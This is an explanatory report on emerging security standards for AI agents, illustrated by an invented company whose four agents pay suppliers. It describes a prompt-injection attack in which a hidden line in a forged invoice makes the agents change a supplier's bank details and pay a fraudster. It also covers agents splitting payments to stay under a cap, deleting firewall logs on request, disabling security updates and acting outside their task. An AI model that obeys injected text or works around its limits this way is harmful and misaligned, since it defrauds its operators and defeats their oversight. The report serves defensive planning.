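# Standards for AI agents: safety baselines, limits on autonomy and inference integrity

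## AI agents, standards and what makes a control usable

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with some independence from its operator. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid invoice, while an agent can find the invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. Standards for AI agents set out how organisations should secure these systems, how much they should let them do alone and how they can check the results. They come mainly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary guidelines, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), government cyber security agencies, and the large vendors of models and agent software. Most of their work specific to agents is still a draft, a plan or voluntary advice. The older security controls that organisations already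 use were designed for people and ordinary programs.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told NIST in March 2026 that "AI agent" has no rigorous, settled definition yet, and considered this healthy in some ways while developers are still trying out many designs. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses a broad working description of an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. An agent's discretion distinguishes it from a scheduled payment run, because the model picks the next step instead of following one that a programmer wrote beforehand.

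### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which by itself can only read and produce text. Ordinary software turns that text into action. The software gives the model a goal, a list of available tools and any information the task needs. The model responds with a request to use one of the tools, for example to search a mailbox. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or the software stops it.

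Memory is whatever the software stores from earlier steps or tasks and feeds back to the model later. Credentials are the keys or tokens the agent uses to prove that it is allowed to access a mailbox, database or bank account, and the permissions attached to them limit what the agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US co-wrote, lists much the same parts, plus external data sources and planning workflows. The agencies warn that every part gives an attacker another way into the system.

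How well a limit holds depends a good deal on where in the system an organisation puts it. A sentence in the model's instructions ("never pay more than $5,000") works only if the model follows it, and the agencies note that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their objectives. If the payment system rejects any order above $5,000 that arrives with the agent's credential, the limit holds whatever text the model produces.

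### A supplier-payment system

Take an invented company whose finance department has put four agents to work on paying suppliers. One coordinates the other three.

| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | The list of open tasks; reports from the other three agents | The status of each task | Instructions to the other three agents; questions to finance staff |
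| Invoice agent | Suppliers' emails and attached invoices; purchase orders | Draft invoice records | Supplier, amount and due date, to the coordinating agent |
| Supplier-records agent | The supplier file; instructions to update it | Suppliers' bank details | Confirmations to the coordinating agent |
| Payment agent | Invoice records; suppliers' bank details | The payment ledger | Payment orders to the bank, up to $5,000 each |

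A member of staff releases anything larger. The agent that reads strangers' emails cannot touch the bank details, and the agent that changes the bank details cannot pay anyone. Even with these safeguards, the arrangement goes beyond what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and moving money is sensitive and not low-risk.

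### Where agents strain older controls

Suppose a fraudster emails the company an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The fraudster has added a line in small print, addressed to any software that reads the invoice, saying that the supplier's account number has changed and that the record must be updated before the invoice is processed. The invoice agent passes this instruction to the coordinating agent as though it were part of the job. The coordinating agent tells the supplier-records agent to change the number, and the payment agent sends $4,900 to the fraudster.

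This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. FedScoop reported that NIST staff have tested agents against attacks of this type, known as agent hijacking. A forged letter can deceive a human clerk about a fact, but an injected line works on an agent as a command. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's document as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. Database programmers dealt with a similar weakness by sending commands and data through separate channels. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on Perplexity's experience of running agents for millions of users. It lists the separation of code and data, the boundaries of authority and the predictability of execution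 among the core assumptions that agents change.

In the example, the boundary of authority fails even though no agent exceeds its permissions. The fraudster lacks permission to edit a bank record, but uses an agent that has it to make the change. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, involving a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

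An agent's actions are hard to predict because it chooses its steps as it runs. A reviewer can't list in advance the files it will open, as they could by reading an ordinary program. An agent can also take a bad step without any attacker being involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots.

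An agent's speed also weakens the $5,000 limit, which caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments. A clerk would need much of the day to release forty fraudulent payments of $4,900, and a colleague might notice. An agent could release all forty, $196,000 in total, before anyone checks the ledger.

A less obvious problem concerns separation of duties, the rule that whoever sets up a payee should not also pay it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) explains the rule as a way to reduce malicious activity "without collusion", since two people would have to conspire. The company's version is a much weaker barrier than two clerks who can each refuse, even though it appears to comply by giving the two permissions to different agents. Both agents take orders from the coordinating agent, and if all four agents run on the same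 model, a text that misleads one may well mislead another.

The older controls still have some use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong inside an organisation's existing cyber security framework. In the same guidance, they acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents and that the relevant standards are immature. In January 2026, NIST asked industry whether some existing best practices may be inappropriate for agents.

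### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

Documents about AI agents have similar titles but differ greatly in how binding they are. A law binds the people and organisations it covers, and a court or regulator can penalise them for breaking it. A standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, is a text that a recognised body has agreed through a formal procedure. Companies may ignore a standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A guideline is advice, even when a government agency writes it.

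SP 800-53 is advice for private companies, which can adopt as much or as little of it as they like, but it is binding on US federal departments. The U.S. Department of Education (2023) bases its access-control standard on a chain of requirements that runs from a 2014 federal law, through a circular from the White House budget office and the federal standard FIPS 200, to SP 800-53. The department's offices, employees, contractors, external service providers and system users must all comply.

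Profiles and overlays adapt general texts to particular cases. A profile selects and ranks a framework's outcomes for one use, as NIST's Generative AI Profile does for its AI Risk Management Framework. An overlay starts from a baseline, which is an organisation's minimum set of controls, and adds or changes controls to suit a technology. NIST is preparing overlays for AI systems and says that organisations are not required to use them. An overlay becomes binding when someone with authority adopts it. The U.S. Department of Education (2025), for example, revised its standard to include values from outside overlays, such as one for high-value assets.

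A concept paper sets out a plan but contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that announced the AI overlays, contains a proposed action plan, a list of intended use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, and an invitation to comment. A request for information, like the one NIST issued in January 2026, belongs to an even earlier stage and consists of questions.

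### Least privilege as a finished control

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families. AC-6, least privilege, belongs to the access-control family and is an example of a standards body's finished control.

Under AC-6, an organisation must give its users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The quoted phrase covers software, so the requirement applies to agents even though it doesn't mention them. NIST's accompanying discussion adds that processes should run at privilege levels no higher than necessary, and that organisations should consider creating extra roles and accounts to achieve this. The invented company would therefore replace its shared finance account with a separate account for each of its four agents, and the invoice agent's account would not be able to write to the supplier file.

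Ten numbered enhancements follow, each tightening or extending the basic control. AC-6(7) requires a review of privileges but leaves two blanks, for how often the review takes place and which roles or classes of users it covers. The company has nothing definite to comply with until it fills these in, for example with "every 30 days" and "all four agent accounts". After each review, it must reassign or remove the privileges that no longer match its needs.

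A companion volume, SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022) issued in final form in January 2022, gives an assessment procedure for each control. *AC - Access Control*, a web rendering of NIST's machine-readable data, reproduces the one for AC-6(7). The assessor has to determine that the organisation reviews the stated privileges at the stated frequency, and that it reassigns or removes them where necessary. The records to examine include:

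- the list of roles and the privileges assigned to them;
- the reviews that validated those privileges;
- records of privileges removed or reassigned;
- configuration settings and audit records.

The assessor also interviews the reviewers, security staff and administrators, and tests the mechanisms that implement the review.

At the company, an assessor could pick a permission that the last review marked as unnecessary and check whether it has been removed. For the basic control, the assessor could try to edit a bank record from the invoice agent's account, and the attempt should fail. NIST allows assessors to tailor these procedures and warns against treating them as a checklist. It says the purpose is to find out how far controls are implemented correctly, work as intended and produce the desired outcome.

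Agents cause trouble with the desired outcome. The company could satisfy AC-6 and its review enhancement in full and still pay the fraudster, because the supplier-records agent needs the right to change bank details to do its job. Least privilege limits what an agent can do but does not establish on whose behalf it acts. AC-6(8) comes closest to doing so, because it stops specified software from running at higher privilege than the users who execute it. But a stranger who emails an invoice is hardly a user executing the agent in the sense NIST intended. AC-6(9), which requires a log of privileged functions, would help the company reconstruct the fraud afterwards, provided the company counts a change of bank details as a privileged function.

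### Five tests of readiness

The features that make AC-6 usable are general enough to help judge newer work on agents. The five tests below are inferred from that one example, and no standards body has adopted them.

1. **The text is final.** NIST published the current revision of SP 800-53 in September 2020, and the changes it listed for the minor release of 27 August 2025 do not touch AC-6. A draft can change between the day a company builds to it and the day an auditor arrives.

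2. **The requirement is specific.** It has to settle who does what, to which accounts, and how often, or leave marked blanks for the organisation to fill. "Maintain appropriate oversight of agents" fails, because almost any arrangement would satisfy it.

3. **An assessor can check it.** There must be records to examine and mechanisms to test, so that two competent assessors looking at the same system would reach roughly the same finding.

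4. **Products implement it.** Operating systems, databases and cloud platforms have long let administrators grant and withhold permissions account by account. Agents ask more of a product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on a stale approval, so a product for agents should repeat the check at each action.

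5. **Evidence shows that it reduces harm.** AC-6 itself does only moderately well here. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists attack techniques against which the control protects, among them the theft of access tokens and the creation of new accounts. A mapping of this type records a judgement that the control is relevant. It does not measure how many attacks fail because of it.

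The test results do not add up to a score, because a control can fail one test and still be useful. A spending cap from an unfinished draft fails the first test, but the company could put it in place tomorrow and lose less money to fraud. It could not tell an auditor that it meets a standard. A control that passes for ordinary software may also not pass for an agent. AC-6 passes the first four tests for a payroll program with little dispute. For the coordinating agent, whether it passes the second test is in doubt, because the access that a task makes "necessary" depends on how narrowly the company has defined the task. An instruction such as "get the suppliers paid" would justify almost any access.

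## Sorting the documents by authority and stage

The first of the five tests, whether a text is final, is usually the easiest to apply because standards bodies print the stage on the cover or the web page. But a final text may still have no force. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes for NIST what companies and researchers told the agency about the security of agents. NIST has published the report as AI 800-5, but it contains opinions and no requirements. A company sorting documents on agents needs to know how far along each one is and who, if anyone, can make it binding.

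### How NIST writes a guideline

NIST often starts with a concept paper and a call for comments. It may then publish an outline with the planned chapters and perhaps a few sample entries. The public draft is the first version with full text. Anyone can comment on it, usually for a month or two. NIST then revises the draft, sometimes issues a second one, and publishes the final version. The agency can drop a project at any point, so a concept paper may not lead to a guideline.

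The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to managing the risks of AI, followed roughly this route and took eighteen months. NIST requested information in July 2021, issued a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022, and published the framework in January 2023. Security controls can take longer. NIST released the first public draft of the current SP 800-53 in August 2017 and the final text in September 2020. These two cases suggest that a guideline that began with a concept paper in early 2026 would be final between spring 2027 and 2029.

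NIST's work on agents may well fall towards the slow end of its range. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from existing standards, issued a concept paper on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre begins such work. The centre received around 650 emailed replies to the paper, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

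The company with the four payment agents can still use unfinished documents. It can read a concept paper to learn which problems NIST considers worth solving. It can also copy a rule from a public draft into its own policy, note the draft's date, and check the wording again when the final version appears.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The voting members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and a proposal must pass through fixed stages.

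| Stage | What exists | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item | A subject that the committee is not yet ready to start on | Up to three years, after which the item lapses |
| New proposal | A title, a scope and a case for the work | A vote of 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee shortens it |
| Working draft | Text that a group of experts is still writing | No fixed time |
| Committee draft | A text on which the committee's members comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each round |
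| Enquiry draft | A nearly complete text on which all national bodies vote | 12 weeks, after about 8 weeks for translation |
| Publication | The finished standard | A last vote of 8 weeks comes first if the enquiry draft needs technical changes |

ISO lets a committee choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication. The committee spends most of that time writing the document and settling comments between votes.

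ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, took just over four years from early preparation to publication in December 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, records that its AI committee set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. Agents built on language models changed a great deal over a comparable period, so an ISO standard started today has to describe agents in terms general enough to apply to several generations of products.

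ISO keeps the committee's working documents behind a user account, so a company that doesn't take part through its national body usually can't read a full draft until the enquiry stage, when ISO sells one. By then the structure is fixed, but the wording can still change.

### SC 42's programme of work

According to ISO, the AI committee, SC 42, develops AI standards and guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Its programme covers basic terms, data, trustworthiness, uses, governance, computational methods, testing and ethical concerns. Five working groups do much of the writing, and joint groups handle subjects shared with other committees, such as testing, which SC 42 works on with the software engineering committee.

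ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the projects that SC 42 approved or put to a ballot at its plenary meetings from October 2019 to April 2023, and none has "agents" in its title. Two are on closely related subjects. The committee agreed in spring 2021 to ballot a project on the controllability of automated AI systems, and in April 2023 to ballot one on guidance for human oversight.

That record ends before most companies had begun to use agents, so it doesn't show whether SC 42 has since started a project on them. ISO's online catalogue lists the number and current stage of each project, and a company should check it before planning around an ISO standard for agents. It should look under both SC 42 and SC 27, because a standard about hijacked agents could reasonably come from either. SC 27 writes the ISO/IEC standards on information security, and SC 42 has repeatedly re-established a group to work with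 it.

SC 42 also has links to the American work. ANSI runs its secretariat, its chair is American, and its Japanese national body sent NIST a comment on agent security in 2026.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST gathered its own work on agents under one heading on 17 February 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that deals with AI developers on standards and testing, announced the programme in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It has three pillars:

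1. help industry to develop standards for agents, and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies;
2. foster open-source protocols, the shared formats through which agents connect to tools and to each other, with the developers who maintain them;
3. pay for and carry out research on the security and identity of agents.

The order of the pillars shows that NIST expects industry to write the main standards for agents. NIST offers meetings, research and guidelines in support. Under the research pillar, it also intends to build security evaluations that help protocol developers and let customers compare products. These evaluations could reach the payments company sooner than a standard would, as test results for a product it is thinking of buying.

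Three requests for public input accompanied the launch. The request for information on agent security had been open since 8 January and closed on 9 March. Comments on the identity paper closed on 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions for April on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury identified the sectors as financial services, health care and education, and told clients that early participants might help shape standards "before they influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions."

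The written requests have produced summaries of the responses. CAISI intended the listening sessions to lead to concrete projects in key sectors, but no published results were known by December 2026. This matters for the payments company because finance was one of the three sectors, and the company most lacks rules for agents that move money.

### What the filings asked for

The questions in the request for information fell into five groups: threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess security, limits on the environments in which agents run, and wider needs such as research. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) explained that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 80 substantive filings.

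The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, among others, wanted overlays or profiles for SP 800-53 and related documents. Companies that have already paid to comply with those documents have an obvious interest in this approach. It is also cheaper for the payments company, whose auditors know SP 800-53.

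Many filers also agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt injection, as in the hidden line in the supplier's invoice. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, the security software company Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued that training a model to resist such text is not enough. They wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule every time, such as the payment system that rejects any order above $5,000. Other filings cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past the defences in more than 90% of attempts.

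The controls that filers most often recommended were least privilege, isolation of the agent from other systems, and supervision while it runs, but they differed over details. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted each agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers are the usual cheaper alternative, but containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so an agent that breaks into that core could reach the other containers.

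ServiceNow, Docusign and others wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint. Several filers considered the tools for monitoring agents immature. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the definitions in existing federal incident rules don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access its operator granted.

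The filings are a poor sample of the organisations that use agents, because vendors of models, identity services, cloud platforms and monitoring tools wrote a large share of them. Several of these vendors recommended the kind of product they sell. Their agreement that models cannot reliably resist prompt injection deserves more weight than their agreement on remedies, since a model developer gains little by admitting this weakness.

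### Voluntary guidance or firmer requirements

Trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, BSA and TechNet, urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive. ACT, which represents app developers, added that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. A voluntary guideline can still be prescriptive, for example if it calls for an enforcement layer outside the model, so the filers were arguing about how specific the text should be as well as its legal force. Riggs and colleagues found that commenters wanted government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards, all of which stop short of regulation.

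Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that legal form matters as much as the associations suppose. They think a voluntary NIST standard tends to gain force in practice, because courts can use it as the measure of reasonable care in a negligence case, federal buyers can copy it into purchasing terms, and insurers can ask about it before offering cover. If the payments company lost $196,000 to forged invoices and sued the vendor of its agents, the vendor's lawyers might well ask whether the company had followed NIST's advice.

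They also worry about competition, because several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity and whichever one NIST picks would become the default for everyone else. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and they don't claim that standards for agents will harm competition. They note that no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the framework.

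The associations seldom mention that a text loose enough to suit every member would probably fail the test of specificity, leaving an assessor with nothing to check. SP 800-53 offers a workable compromise, because controls such as AC-6(7) contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. NIST could similarly require that software outside the model reject payments above a stated amount and let each organisation set the amount, so that a small firm and a bank could both comply with the same requirement.

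Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts the voluntary federal process in the US with binding duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. The comparison it draws on concerns highly capable models released by developers, and is little help to a company that wants to know how its payment agents should behave.

### Other bodies at work on agents

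Many groups besides NIST and ISO work on AI standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, writes that new groups seem to appear almost weekly, but that they directly duplicate each other's work less than one might expect, because groups with similar names often work on different problems.

| Body | Work that bears on agents | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|
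| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies | A focus group on trust and identity; security texts in Study Group 17 | Preparatory reports from the focus group; voluntary recommendations from the study group |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites | Voluntary internet standards |
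| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | A community group on agent protocols | Community reports, which are not W3C standards |
| ETSI, a European standards body | Baseline security requirements for AI systems in general | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites them |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | A project on a common interface for language-model agents | Voluntary standards |
| OpenID Foundation | Protocols for signing in and granting access; a 2025 white paper on identity for agents | Voluntary specifications; the white paper has no requirements |
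| Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group | Advice on the secure design of agent systems | Advice |
| Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools | An open specification that vendors adopt by choice |

The protocols in the last row may affect the payments company first. A protocol becomes a standard in practice once enough products use it, and the company will probably buy a product that uses one without having voted or commented on the protocol.

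ITU has the longest list of projects with agents in the title. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 work items in Study Group 17, ITU's security group. The group had eight under way before its June 2026 meeting and added seventeen there. They include security requirements for agents, methods for evaluating them, rules for how an agent calls other agents and tools, and guidelines for the orchestration software that directs several agents. The group approved none of the items at that meeting, but one, a general text on security requirements for AI systems, reached "determination", which means the group considers it mature enough to consult member states on. The group planned further meetings for 7 October and 9 December, so the count may have changed.

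The focus group, which ITU launched on 9 July 2026, works at an earlier stage. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) describes such groups as ITU's usual way of gathering experts before a formal standard exists. According to IT-Online, the planned outputs include shared definitions, reference architectures, security benchmarks and a roadmap for later standards. ITU excludes agent protocols and AI governance from the group's scope. Its examples of possible work include an analysis of how agents that make payments should prove their identity and authority, which is close to the invented company's problem. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, the first meeting is on 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO in Paris. Participation is free and open to non-members. The group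 reports to Study Group 17, which would still have to turn any result into a recommendation.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their publications wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the older term no longer captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

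For now the order changes only the name. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that SI covers whatever the existing federal definition of AI covers: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. That definition includes software that sorts invoices. Philosophers and AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a reader who assumes that meaning in a NIST document will misread it.

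Earlier documents keep their wording, so a search for US guidance on agents now needs both terms. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses that name and gives voluntary advice from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, on agents that exceed their instructions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, also applies the new term to a workshop held the previous May, four months before the order.

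The legal meaning could still change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" (SI). Only Congress can enact one. Until it does, a company that signs a federal contract should ask for the contract to define the term, because the company's own policies and the ISO standards will still use "AI".

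### Documents specific to agents, December 2026

Each date below marks the latest known stage.

| Document or project | Body | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | NIST | Closed 9 March 2026 | None; it consists of questions |
| Summary of the responses (AI 800-5) | NIST | Published May 2026 | None; it reports opinions |
| Control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | NIST | In preparation, after a concept paper of August 2025 | Voluntary; binding where an authority adopts them |
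| Agent identity and authorization | NIST | Concept paper, February 2026; comments closed 2 April | None |
| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Voluntary |
| Report of the incident workshop (IR 8621) | NIST | Final, November 2026 | None; it reports findings and plans |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Published 2026 | Advice |
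| Security requirements and guidelines for AI agents (X.S-AIA) | ITU | In development, June 2026 | None yet; voluntary if approved |
| Security requirements for autonomous AI agents (X.aaia-sec) | ITU | New work item, June 2026 | None yet; voluntary if approved |
| Reports on trust and identity for agents | ITU focus group | First meeting set for 30 November 2026 | None; preparation for later standards |
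| Web Bot Auth | IETF | In a working group, October 2026 | None yet; voluntary if approved |

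## Defining the risks of one agent and of many working together

The bodies that write about agents disagree on what an agent is and group its risks differently. The payments company has to settle both points before it can fill in a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its likelihood, its impact, its owner and the level at which someone must act.

### What counts as an agent

NIST's working description of an agent requires a generative model and software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define agentic systems slightly more broadly, as containing one or more agents that rely on an AI model, "such as an LLM" (a large language model), to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. They say these systems differ from ordinary language models in that they accomplish underspecified objectives,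 act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the six agencies, describes agents more narrowly on its own website than the joint text does. Its page, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, describes agents as relying on large language models and acting without human intervention. The joint text rules out only "continuous" human intervention, though it drops that qualifier when it contrasts agents with generative AI. At the payments company, staff release every payment above $5,000, so a literal reader of the Canadian sentence could argue that the system is not agentic when it handles those payments.

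ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard for AI terms, has the broadest definition, which arguably covers even a thermostat. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals.

Applied to four systems that a finance department might own, the definitions give different answers:

| System | NIST | The six agencies | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
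| A payment run that follows fixed rules | No | No, because it has no AI model | Arguably |
| A statistical model that scores payments for fraud and blocks the worst | No, because the model is not generative | Possibly, although they write mainly about language models | Yes |
| A chatbot that can look up an invoice | Doubtful, because it has one tool and changes nothing | Doubtful, because it makes no long-term plans | Probably |
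| The four payment agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree on the payment agents and differ on the simpler systems, but none is based on how much damage a system could do. A risk register is more useful if it records what each system can change or send, rather than whether its owner calls it an agent. The chatbot, for example, could leak an invoice but couldn't pay one.

### What counts as several agents

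NIST plans separate control overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems, so a company will have to know which it has. NIST's January 2026 description covers both without distinguishing between them. The six agencies refer to multi-agent systems throughout their guidance but never define the term.

A workable definition of a multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or share resources. This leaves open how to count the agents. The payments company might run all four of its agents on one model, so counting models would give one. Counting roles gives four, but that number changes if the coordinating agent creates a temporary helper to clear a backlog. The agencies call this "spawning" a sub-agent and warn that operators can't always see it happen. Counting identities works better, because the company can list and revoke each separate set of credentials.

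The definition also covers agents with different owners. If a supplier uses an agent to chase late payments and that agent messages the company's invoice agent, the two form a multi-agent system that neither business designed. Nobody at the company can inspect the supplier's agent or limit its permissions.

### The same loss with and without an attacker

If $4,900 goes to the wrong account, a fraudster may have hidden an instruction in an invoice, or the supplier-records agent may have miscopied a digit from a genuine request. The ledger looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. The company can estimate how often its agents miscopy digits and add a check that catches most of the mistakes. A fraudster will reuse a method that works and change it when the company blocks it.

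In its Federal Register notice (2026), NIST set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and asked about risks that come from the model inside the agent. These include attacks through the data the model receives in training or in use.

In some cases, an attacker misuses an agent without tricking it or breaking into anything. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to write to a company's file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The fault is that the agent had permission to delete the logs and would accept the request from anyone.

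US agencies use the distinction to classify incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident involves actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so the forged invoice would not count as one. NIST may also divide its incident-response guide similarly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

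The term "rogue agent" has two meanings. The six agencies use it for an agent that an attacker has compromised, for instance through stolen credentials, while the National Law Review uses it for an agent that departs from its instructions on its own. A risk register that lists "rogue agent" should state which meaning applies.

### Lists of attacks

NIST's most detailed work on attacks is SP 2400-102, an initial public draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), as the draft is titled, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft in its announcement as focused on attacks on agentic systems. The draft has a new index of those attacks, alongside a general one, so that readers can refer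 to individual entries.

The draft continues a series whose previous edition came from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. For generative models, NIST lists four broad classes of attack in that edition. The payments company could meet all of them:

- Evasion: an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example an invoice image that a person reads as $400 and the model reads as $4,000.
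- Poisoning: an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns.
- Privacy attacks: an attacker extracts information that the system should keep to itself, such as suppliers' account numbers.
- Misuse: someone gets a model to produce what its owner has forbidden.

The forged invoice shows what the finer classification adds. The attack happens while the system is in use, not during training, and its goal is to alter a record. The fraudster only needs to be able to email the company and does not need to know which model reads the email. An entry with these details is more informative than "prompt injection" because it identifies the mailbox as the place where outsiders get in. Until NIST issues a final version, the company should record the draft's date next to any index entry it cites.

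Companies may find it easier to start with the list from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used rankings of software weaknesses. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OWASP released its top ten for agentic applications on 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes the list in a governance framework. The table below applies each entry to the payments company, and its last two columns are judgements about that example.

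| OWASP entry | What it could look like at the company | Needs an attacker? | Needs several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden line in an invoice gives the agent a new task | Yes | No |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The payment agent splits a $9,800 invoice into two payments of $4,900 to stay under its limit | No | No |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the supplier-records agent's stolen token | Usually | No |
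| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An add-on for reading PDF files contains hostile code | Usually | No |
| Unexpected code execution | The invoice agent runs a script attached to an email | Usually | No |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier stays in memory and affects later invoices | Usually | No |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message reaches the payment agent in the coordinating agent's name | Yes | Yes |
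| Cascading failures | One misread total spreads to the invoice record, the payment and the ledger | No | Usually |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Staff release a $40,000 payment because the agent's summary sounds certain | Not always | No |
| Rogue agents | An agent continues to issue payments outside its task | Not always | No |

Only insecure communication between agents requires a second agent. The other entries could apply to one agent with enough tools, so even a company with a single agent should work through most of the list.

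The entries also overlap. Straiker, which sells security testing for agents, describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, and people miss the failures because they trust the agent's confident output. If a company enters each link as a separate risk, it may count one fraud four times. It would be better to record the whole chain as one risk and attach a control to each link.

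NeuralTrust states that every entry is backed by a documented real-world incident. Such incidents show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Security vendors also sell products to counter these risks.

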